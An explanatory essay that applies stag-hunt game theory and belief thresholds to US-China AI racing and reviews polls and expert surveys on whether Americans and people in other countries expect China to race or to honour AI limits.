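# What surveys show about whether Americans, Chinese and experts expect the rival to race in AI

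## Which beliefs would keep an AI race going

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians, company heads and scholars often describe them as being in a race. Here, racing means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of the other side, and restraint means accepting limits or a slower pace for the sake of safety. A government that would gladly accept limits if its rival did too may still race if it expects the rival to race, so each side's expectations can affect what both do. Polls, expert surveys and survey experiments (which give randomly chosen groups different wordings and compare their answers) offer some evidence about those expectations. Interpreting that evidence takes a little game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

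In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which quotes the recommendation, judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and that the United States should take care not to provoke China. Xiao (2025) writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that China sees American export controls and investment screening as an effort to contain its AI development, though Washington presents them as protection for its own security.

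Scholars of international relations call this pattern the security dilemma. One state takes steps for its own safety, and another sees them as a threat and responds in kind. Xiao traces the term to the political scientist John Herz, who proposed it in 1950. The classic analysis, Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), gives the British navy before the First World War as one example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut those countries off from their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

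### The assurance game

Jervis starts from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if all of them stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, that hunter gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but one who suspects that a neighbor will run does better to run too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, because the hunters lack assurance that the others will stay.

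When two powers each choose whether to race in AI or restrain, each side has four possible payoffs, conventionally labeled R, T, P and S. A side gets R if both restrain, T if only it races, P if both race, and S if only the other races. In an assurance game, the order from best to worst is R, T, P, S. Jervis ranks joint disarmament, arming alone, an arms race and being disarmed alone in the same order. The numbers below are only illustrative.

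| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| You race | T = 3 | P = 2 |

One could explain the payoffs in this table as follows. If both sides hold back, both get safer AI, but later. Racing alone wins the lead but produces a rushed system, and the player in this table does not think the lead is worth that. If both race, neither gets far ahead and both face the dangers. The worst result for the player is to hold back while the rival races and takes the lead.

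Two of these outcomes are stable. If both sides show restraint, neither gains by switching to racing, because it would get 3 instead of 4. If both race, neither gains by stopping alone, because it would get 0 instead of 2. The second outcome is a race equilibrium, and both sides would prefer mutual restraint to it.

### The belief threshold

How confident in the rival does a player have to be before restraint is the better bet? Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraining pays R with probability q and S otherwise, so it is worth qR + (1 − q)S on average. Racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is at least as good when

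q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is what a player gains by joining a restrained rival, weighted by the chance of having one. The right side is what it loses by restraining against a rival that races. Solving for q gives the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraining is the better choice:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the numbers in the table, this threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. A player who sees a 60 percent chance that the rival will restrain itself expects 2.4 from restraining and 2.6 from racing, and so races. At 70 percent, the player expects 2.8 from restraining and 2.7 from racing, and so restrains. At 60 percent, the player races despite thinking the rival will probably hold back, so beliefs can keep a race going without being pessimistic in the everyday sense.

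The threshold depends on the payoffs and can change a lot with S. If S in the table drops from 0 to −4, the threshold rises from 67 to 86 percent. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and illustrates it with the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In the table's terms, the two sides disagreed about S. Opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

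Danger from the technology itself has the opposite effect. An AI system that escapes human control would harm the country that restrained as well as the one that built it. Suppose this risk takes one point off every outcome in which either country races, so that T, P and S become 2, 1 and −1. The gap between P and S stays the same, but racing alone is now worse relative to joint restraint, so the threshold falls to one half. If two racers are more dangerous than one, P drops further than S and the threshold falls again. Other things equal, then, someone who fears AI more should need less trust in the rival to favor restraint.

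The same formula appears in the literature in several forms. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2024) states it as a ceiling on mistrust, which is one third for the payoffs in the table. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the standard model of trust between states, built by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for which the threshold is one half. Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. This is a belief about what the rival wants, which can differ from q, the belief about what it will do.

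### When expectations stop mattering

These results depend on the order of the payoffs, and changing a single number can make the rival's conduct irrelevant. If T rises from 3 to 5, so that a solo lead beats joint restraint, racing scores higher against both a restrained rival (5 against 4) and a racing one (2 against 0). The formula then gives a threshold of 200 percent, which is higher than any probability can be. If T stays at 3 but S rises from 0 to 3, because a player thinks staying out of a race is better than joining it even if the rival gets ahead, restraint scores one point higher whatever the rival does. The formula then fails because it divides by zero.

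This gives three types of player:

- A conditional player restrains if it is confident enough that the rival will, and races otherwise.
- A player that races regardless would take the lead even from a rival it fully trusted to hold back. These are the preferences of the well-known prisoner's dilemma.
- A player that restrains regardless would hold back even if it were certain that the rival was racing.

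(The arithmetic also allows a player that races only when it expects the rival to hold back, as in the game of chicken. Optimism sets that player going, so it has little to do with a race that runs on pessimism.)

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, as the racers assume, then a state that tried to build it would invite attack from its rivals, and would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. Informed states should therefore prefer joint restraint, and race only if they believe that others will.

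The opposing view is that each side would keep going even if the other stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. But that warning is about S, the payoff from restraining alone, which every conditional player already believes is bad. To show that a country would race regardless, one has to argue that T, the payoff from racing alone, is higher than R, the payoff when both sides restrain. That is much harder to argue if the technology is dangerous.

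In Roussel and colleagues' own model, a state's type depends on how much harm it thinks a loss of control would do, compared with the benefit of winning safely. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Above one threshold of expected harm, a state pauses if its rival is pausing, and above another, it pauses even if the rival races. In what they call the Trust world, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears being the only one to stop. If both think the harm would be low enough, they race whatever they believe about each other, and this is most likely when they are almost level. The two states can also be of different types. Under some conditions, the leader pauses but the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

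*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the payoffs in each round leave no role for expectations about the rival. A player gets 2.4 for being unsafe against a safe rival (T), 2 when both are unsafe (P), 1 when both are safe (R) and 0.6 for being safe against an unsafe rival (S). The unsafe choice therefore gives a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player does. Joint safety can do better only over the whole game, because unsafe play builds up a risk of disaster. Two players who are always safe average 59 points, while two who are always unsafe average 68 points times the chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety is better if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent. Players who look only one round ahead have no reason to choose safety, however much they trust each other.

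A survey therefore has to measure both what people prefer and what they expect the rival to do. Suppose that 80 percent of a country's citizens think the rival will race. If most of them would race or hold back regardless of what the rival did, their expectation doesn't explain their choice. It matters only for conditional players, whose choice depends on what they think the rival will do.

### Why trust on one side is not enough

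Suppose each power would race only if it expected the other to. If both expect a race, both will race, and each will see its expectation confirmed. Their behavior will look the same as that of two powers that would race regardless. This is the main reason not to treat the rival's present behavior as proof of what it would do under other conditions.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, each side may be facing a "bad type" that always chooses conflict, and peace is possible only if both sides' mistrust is below a certain level. If everyone knows that the first country is benign, but the first country thinks the second is probably bad, then the first arms itself, and the second, knowing this, has to arm too. When both choose at the same time, conflict remains an equilibrium even if trust is high, because a benign country that expects aggression will match it.

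Beliefs about the other side's beliefs, which academics call second-order beliefs, can cause trouble on their own. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) studied two countries that each get a slightly imprecise reading of whether attack or defense has the advantage. A country whose reading clearly favors attack will defect. A country whose reading favors attack a little less sees a fair chance that the other's favors it more, so it defects too. The same reasoning then applies to countries with still better readings, until none cooperates, even those certain that both sides prefer peace and that the other knows it. In its simplest form, the result requires a belief threshold above one half, such as two thirds. Acharya and Ramsay offer this endless chain of reasoning as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them, not as a literal description.

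Other work is more hopeful. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that states can build trust through costly signals, which are gestures that a trustworthy state is more willing to risk than an untrustworthy one. When Yoder and Haynes had laboratory subjects play a version of this game, the signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted, but the players cooperated less than the model implied, and low initial trust made cooperation noticeably harder. Starting beliefs seem to matter more for people than for the theory's rational players.

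### What different survey questions can measure

Survey questions about AI rivalry come in several kinds, and they touch different parts of the game. The sample wordings here are invented.

| Kind of question | Sample wording | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | "Which country is ahead in AI today, the United States or China?" | The starting position and, loosely, how much T and S matter to people |
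| Trade-off | "Should the United States slow down AI to make it safer, even if China gets ahead?" | S against P |
| Compliance | "If both countries signed a treaty to limit advanced AI, how likely is China to keep it?" | q, given an agreement |
| Conditional expectation | "If the United States stopped building more powerful AI for two years, how likely is China to stop too?" | q, given one's own restraint |
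| Second-order belief | "Do most people in China expect the United States to slow down on AI, or to race?" | The rival's q, as seen from one's own side |

Most published polls ask standing or trade-off questions, which say little about q.

How to interpret an answer to a trade-off question depends on whether the question specifies what China does. The sample question above does, so a respondent who says no is ranking P over S, and could be either a conditional player or one who would race regardless. Distinguishing the two would require asking again with China holding back. A looser wording, such as a choice between "safety" and "staying ahead of China", leaves respondents to make their own assumptions about what China will do. Their answers then mix preference with expectation, and the two can't be separated afterwards.

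A poll that offers only leading or falling behind leaves out the possibility that neither country races. Jervis found the same omission in a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. On that comparison, building the railway looked sensible. The memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

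Compliance and conditional-expectation questions come closest to the belief in the formula, but they are not interchangeable, because a treaty may come with inspections and a unilateral pause does not. The threshold also changes if the rival can watch what you do and respond. Suppose the rival will certainly race if you do. Racing then yields 2 and never 3, while restraint yields 4 if the rival follows and 0 if it does not, so the threshold drops from two thirds to one half. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add the chance that the rival misreads a peaceful move as a hostile one. If that happens one time in ten, and the rival then races, the threshold rises to about 56 percent. A question about whether China is racing now would not capture any of these factors.

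### States are not single players

Unlike a hunter in Rousseau's stag hunt, a state is not a single decision-maker. Jervis pointed out that a state's leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a rival that sincerely restrains itself today may have different leaders in a few years. Domestic interests also change the payoffs. Restraint is harder when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake, and easier when money is short at home.

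Governments also do not build most AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that private firms in the United States appear to have more drive and more means to build such systems than the state does, although the government has begun to buy from them for military purposes. In most of the role-playing games behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which simulated the development of advanced AI, states raced through their companies. So a respondent who says that "China" will race may mean the party leadership, the army or a handful of firms, and these could behave quite differently.

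It also matters whose beliefs a survey measures. Leaders and officials would decide whether to race, as would the heads of AI companies in a different way. Their expectations are the ones that belong in the formula, and they are the hardest to survey. Jervis says that decision makers generally act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the vulnerability they have. Ordinary citizens do not choose whether to race, but they can make restraint politically easier or harder for those who do, most obviously where there are elections. Their opinions are also visible abroad, where officials may take them as a hint of what the other country's public would let its government do. An American president who privately put the chance of Chinese restraint at 70 percent might still race if most voters put it at 30 percent and an opponent were ready to call any pause a surrender.

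## Four readings of the survey evidence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported the debate for the Chinese newspaper Global Times and cited Chinese experts who saw little difference between the two camps. They thought both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance, including the camp that proposed slowing down.

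There are roughly four positions on how common such expectations are, whether they are right, and how much they matter. Some of the people who hold these positions run polls. Others write about China or arms control and cite no polls, but their claims still imply something about what surveys should find.

### China would cheat, so restraint is unsafe

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank. They argue that American companies would more or less obey a limit on AI because American courts enforce treaties, while in China the Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it. They say China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations. They compare an AI treaty to Soviet arms control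 and to the Versailles Treaty, which Germany violated without consequences.

They also think China would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up, because it is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware that runs them. This is how they explain China's enthusiasm for international AI rules, including its 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors could not fix this, because the same AI model might do legal work one hour and help with a phishing scam or protein design the next, with no visible change in the equipment. They add that countries compete over computing time, trained models and engineers, which inspectors cannot count the way they count missiles. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of the article, from a conversation with one of them. They put the chance that a treaty would limit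 cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They advise denying China chips, software and talent, and developing AI as quickly as possible.

If Dodge and Hochberg are right about cheating, then q, the probability that the rival restrains, is below any threshold, and even a country that strongly prefers a joint pause should race. But they also hold that American and Chinese aims for the world order are fundamentally at odds, and they want the United States to keep "technical overmatch". They seem to be describing a country that would take the lead even if it trusted its rival. Someone who prefers joint restraint can still accept their evidence on cheating.

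Their argument about verification is also hard to reconcile with their own policy, which depends on tightening controls on chips. They say that present controls leak badly, and cite a review that found eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. But if the United States and its allies could track chips well enough to deny them to China, the same tracking should help to verify a limit. They could fairly reply that denial only has to slow China down, while a treaty has to catch cheating before it matters. Verification is then a question of degree, however, and "essentially zero" is too confident.

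One can accept much of this logic and still want a slowdown. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) explains to supporters of a slowdown why acting alone would not work, then goes through methods of verification. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) agrees that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, but thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could supply that confidence without trust. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States needs leverage to get a mutual deal.

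Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, disputes how much the United States would lose by restraining itself. The United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI, a lead of several years, whereas its lead in research is a matter of months. It could therefore slow its research and keep its main advantage, computing power. This isn't evidence about how China would behave, but it does raise S, the payoff from restraining alone. If S goes from 0 to 1 in the earlier table, the belief threshold falls from two thirds to one half.

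If pessimism is widespread and well founded, most Americans should expect China to break an agreement, and foreign-policy experts who know China well should expect this at least as strongly. Most of them should still expect it when a question mentions inspections. People who distrust China should also be less willing to accept limits. Surveys would count against this position if experts on China were much more hopeful than the public, or if most of the distrust disappeared when a question mentioned inspections.

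However, polls of Americans cannot establish that their pessimism is well founded. Even if 90 percent of them think China would cheat, whether they are right depends on what Chinese leaders would do, and pollsters cannot easily ask those leaders.

### Voters want safeguards whatever China does

Some pollsters and safety groups think the public's view of China matters much less than politicians assume. Swartz argues this in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, using surveys by the polling firm Change Research. In April 2026, the firm presented registered voters with the trade-off that opponents of regulation often warn about, that strict rules will hand the lead to China. A majority still preferred stricter rules. In an earlier survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz claims that voters hold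 both priorities, and that most choose safety when they have to pick one.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, tried to show in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that support for oversight does not depend on friendly wording. It had voters choose between pairs of policies, attached counterarguments to most of them, and asked about federal oversight in eight different ways. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to both no regulation and a ban on more powerful systems, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar ranking from a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign. The campaign represents actors, musicians and writers, many of whom see AI as a threat to their work.

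The strong version of this position is that most people would rather the US hold back alone than join a race (S above P in game-theory terms), so they would still want it to hold back even if they expected China to race. If so, a president who slowed down would have less to fear from voters than the rhetoric in Washington suggests.

The polls support a weaker claim, because the restraint they cover is mostly regulation. A country can require safety tests and an off switch and still develop AI as fast as those rules allow. Many of the questions also don't mention China. Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, but slower development is not the same as a Chinese lead. The AI Policy Institute paired standards with alternatives such as voluntary review or rules written by companies. Swartz's question comes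 closest to the relevant payoff, but it mentions only a potential loss of the lead. A respondent who thinks that loss is unlikely can choose strict rules without expecting to give up much.

Other answers suggest that many voters want the United States both to show restraint and to stay ahead. *New Polling*, published by the AI Policy Institute in early 2026, found that voters in closely fought districts and states backed guardrails and also wanted to keep AI out of the hands of enemies. In 2024 TIME reported on a poll by the institute in which racing to outpace China was less popular than using America's advantage to impose safety restrictions and testing requirements that would stop any country from building a powerful system. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded from the polling that voters do not see stopping AI development as an option. People who choose the second policy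 in the 2024 poll want the United States to stay strong enough to restrain every country, not to hold back alone and accept a Chinese lead.

The direct test is to compare people who expect China to race with people who do not. If expecting a race doesn't weaken support for restraint, the two groups should support it about equally. Naming China in a question should also change few answers, even if the question says that China will certainly take the lead. A steep fall in support in any of these cases would mean that many respondents support restraint only if they expect China to hold back too.

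### The race is largely a Western story

A third group disputes the others' assumption that Beijing is racing. Its most cited member is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that the companies that are racing are American.

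Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, traces the story to 2017, when China's State Council alarmed American technology and defense circles by publishing a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Around then, Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, and in 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing said it would give China the lead.

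Chinese policy looks different in this account. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims mainly to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an aging population. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring paths toward general AI. The state also hasn't tried to centralize computing power, which a serious government push for AGI would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, but their companies invest far less than American ones.

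Rendall and colleagues add that AI competition lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Even Washington has not raced consistently, since it has loosened export controls on some advanced chips. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. They acknowledge, however, that some of the people who tell the story of an AI race believe it.

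A story about an AI race can lead to a race even if the story is false. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how this might happen. American policymakers came to believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and since October 2022 they have restricted China's access to advanced chips. Officials in Beijing know about this belief. As the technology gets closer, either government may act because it thinks the other is ahead, whether or not that is true. Transformer gives a small example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai. The United States had just released an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

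*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The race story relies on the one it calls the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralize its opponents' defenses. Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the critics of the race story, doubts that Beijing is racing for such an advantage now, but the paper quotes him as finding it plausible that a leader's advantage could one day become permanent.

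Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials and companies in both the United States and China using competition as an argument against regulation. A government that is not racing today might start once it believed there was much to win, so its present plans are limited evidence of what it would do during an American pause. Published plans may also leave out whatever a government wants to hide, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China talks and behaves in public.

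If the race is mostly a Western story, the expectation that China will race should be strongest in the United States, and stronger among politicians and company heads than among specialists on China. It should be weaker in countries less exposed to the story, and accurate information about Chinese policy should change some minds. This reading would be less plausible if people all over the world expected China to race, and even less so if Chinese officials and researchers privately described their own country as racing.

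### Surveys ask about the wrong things

The remaining position is mainly a methodological objection. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how important it is for the United States to lead in AI, whether the United States or China is more advanced, and what AI will do to inequality between countries. None of these questions is about what China would do if the United States held back.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China, and that public opinion and government policy are aligned for now. Such answers are easy to overinterpret, because someone who wants to lead can also want a joint limit. The player in the earlier table would also rather lead a race than run level in one, and could sincerely tell a pollster that leadership matters.

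At least one survey has asked about China's conduct, so the objection goes too far if it says that none has. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked whether respondents trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, and 74 percent did not. But the question didn't measure how likely respondents thought compliance was. One person might put the chance at 5 percent and another at 60, and both might say they don't trust the party. If restraint makes sense only when compliance is more likely than not, the second person should favor it and the first should not.

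Swartz found that most voters wanted to keep the lead and most wanted stricter rules, and sees these as two priorities in a clear order. A skeptic would also question this reading, because the same pattern could come from people who agree with whatever sounds reasonable in each question. If the skeptic is right, answers should change a lot with the wording, and what people say about China should hardly predict which policies they support. The skeptic would be wrong if different pollsters got similar estimates of China's conduct with different wordings, and those estimates predicted who would accept restraint.

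### Where the readings part

The four readings differ least on what Americans expect of China. Dodge and Hochberg would predict distrust because they think China has earned it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh would predict it because Americans have been told for years that the two countries are in a race. Finding a high level of distrust therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right. It would be more informative to know whether Americans would still distrust China if inspections were offered.

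The readings differ more on whether what Americans want depends on their expectation that China will race. If support for restraint depends on what China is likely to do, distrust of China is a political obstacle to a pause. If Swartz is right, that distrust has little effect on whether Americans support one.

Chinese respondents' expectations of the United States matter as much for the race, but the four positions give them different weight. Dodge and Hochberg attribute Chinese behavior to the party's ambitions, so Chinese fears of America play little part in their argument. The view that the story of a race is self-fulfilling holds only if American statements and export controls affect Chinese fears.

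Elites could be more or less pessimistic than the public. American politicians and company heads might be more pessimistic because they spread the story of an AI race or hear it most often. Specialists on China might be more pessimistic because they know its record, or less pessimistic because they have read its plans.

Whether pessimism can be reduced depends partly on its source. People who distrust China because of its record should be reassured mainly by inspections or a change in China's conduct, while better information should reassure those who misread Beijing. A survey experiment can compare the two by describing inspections to some respondents and summarizing Chinese policy for others.

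All of this assumes that people have a stable belief about China's conduct. Someone who has never thought about what China would do during an American pause will usually still give a pollster an answer.

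## Whether people outside China expect it to race or to keep to a limit

Pollsters have often asked Americans which country is ahead in AI, but they seem to have asked only once, in May 2024, whether China would keep an agreement to limit AI. Most respondents had no trust that it would. Pollsters have also asked people in dozens of other countries whether they like China or trust its technology, but they don't seem to have asked them in any large poll what China would do under an AI treaty.

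### Who Americans think is ahead

*What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from June 22 to 28. Asked which country is more advanced in developing AI, 36 percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. People who use AI chatbots were less often unsure than people who don't (28 percent against 38), but 36 percent of each group named China.

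Gallup got similar answers in 2025 without naming China. Only 12 percent of Americans thought their country was moving ahead of others in AI, while 34 percent thought it was keeping pace, 22 percent thought it was falling behind and 32 percent were unsure. Americans rate China even higher on technology in general. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 1,500 adults YouGov surveyed for the Carnegie Endowment in late 2025 said China had a technological advantage over the United States.

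Other polls have had different results. In June 2026, the same month as Pew's survey, the London consultancy Public First found that 51 percent of Americans thought their own country was ahead in AI and 24 percent thought China was. The remaining 25 percent didn't know, so Public First apparently offered no option for a tie. That explains only part of the difference, because even if everyone who told Pew that the countries were equal had chosen the United States, its share would have been only 30 percent.

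Results differ again when people rate each country separately. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 48 percent rated Chinese AI research as better than average or the best in the world, and 48 percent said the same of American research. Many Americans evidently have no settled opinion on who is ahead, and changing the answer options can change which country comes out ahead in a survey.

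Americans are more certain that leading in AI matters, though how certain also depends on the poll. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22 percent said it was extremely important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 21 percent said very important, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too important or not important at all. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 members of its American Life Panel a similar question, using a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or more. When RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, the answers were almost identical, with 38 percent choosing 10 and 72 percent choosing 6 or more.

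All of these questions assume a contest. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to stop all sales of advanced AI chips to China, let respondents reject that premise in a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters in early May. Winning the AI race was very important to 32 percent and somewhat important to 18 percent, while 10 percent said it was not important and 15 percent were not sure. The other 25 percent answered that AI is not a race and that everyone benefits from technological progress. Among Democrats, the share was 35 percent. The answer combines two claims, so some people may have chosen it only because they like technology, but a quarter of voters is a lot for an option that most pollsters leave out.

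Americans may also worry about a Chinese lead without expecting to suffer much from it. In the Carnegie survey, 54 percent said their lives would stay the same if China overtook the United States in power and influence, a few expected to be better off, and only 14 percent expected their lives to become much worse. Chivvis and colleagues infer that the public would not want to make major sacrifices to prevent China from overtaking the United States. If so, the belief threshold would be lower. But the question was about power in general and about people's own lives, so people who expected no change for themselves could still fear for the country.

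### The view from other countries

Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The countries, listed by GZERO Media (2026), include the United States, Japan, Germany, Nigeria, Brazil and Vietnam, but not China. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that respondents in 11 of the countries put China ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a "clear majority" in each of the 11, but the country figures in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* (Wilkins) are all below half.

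| Country | China ahead | United States ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 49% | 36% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| Canada | 40% | 27% |
| France | 40% | 27% |
| United States | 24% | 51% |

People who think China is ahead don't necessarily trust its AI. Public First subtracted the share of people who distrust each country's models from the share who trust them. Japan came first with +22, the United States second with +16, and China tenth with −8. This kind of trust is mostly about whether to use a product, and people don't always avoid products they distrust. The Next Web reports that 19 percent of people outside the United States distrusted American models, and that most people who distrusted them used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

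*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted each of the three to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China, while a median of 60 percent distrusted China. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. At the other extreme, only 7 percent of people in Japan trusted China. In the United States, 13 percent trusted it and 76 percent did not.

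These answers have some bearing on whether people expect China to keep to a limit, because a government that could not control its developers would be a poor treaty partner. But people can distrust Chinese regulation for opposite reasons. Some may think Beijing lets companies do as they like, while others may object that it censors chatbots but be sure it could shut down a laboratory quickly.

General goodwill toward China also does not amount to trust in its AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026, and in most of those countries more people had a favorable view of China than of the United States. A month later, however, Public First found more net trust in American models than in Chinese ones. The two polls covered different countries, so the comparison is rough. In Australia, the share who trust China to act responsibly in the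 world rose eight points in 2026 to 28 percent, only three points below the figure for the United States, according to Lowy Institute's *Trust in China*.

None of this evidence tests whether people less exposed to the idea of an AI race expect less racing from China, as predicted by those who consider the race a largely Western story. The relatively trusting answers from Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia would fit that prediction, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that people in those countries like China more.

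### Being ahead and refusing to stop

People who think China is ahead in AI don't necessarily expect it to race. A country in the lead has presumably been trying hard and might not want to give up its lead, but a limit that froze both sides where they stood would suit the leader better than the follower. Conversely, Dodge and Hochberg are certain that China would cheat but think it is behind.

One American might think China is well ahead in AI and put the chance that it would honor a limit at 80 percent, because the limit would protect its lead. Another might think China is two years behind and put the chance at 20 percent. If both have the payoffs in the earlier table, restraint is the better choice only when that chance is above two thirds, so the first favors restraint and the second favors racing. Pew would count the first among those who say China is more advanced and the second among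 those who say the United States is. Treating belief in a Chinese lead as pessimism about whether China would keep to a limit would therefore misjudge both.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 85 percent of Americans agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. This does not show whether they thought China would keep to a limit. Two countries can race even if each would stop if it were sure the other would too, so respondents could see a race and still believe that China would stop on that condition.

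### The poll on whether China would comply

*Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), from America's New Majority Project, has the only question about compliance. McLaughlin & Associates, a Republican polling firm, interviewed 2,000 registered voters online from May 11 to 14, 2024. It worked with Gingrich360, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company. The pollsters asked how much people trusted the Chinese Communist Party "to comply with potential international agreements" limiting AI development. Four percent had a great deal of trust, 14 percent had some, 74 percent had none and 9 percent didn't know.

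Most Republicans (82 percent) and most Democrats (66 percent) had no trust. The difference by age was much larger. Among baby boomers and older people, 89 percent had no trust, compared with 30 percent of Generation Z, the youngest voters. In Generation Z, 49 percent had at least some trust.

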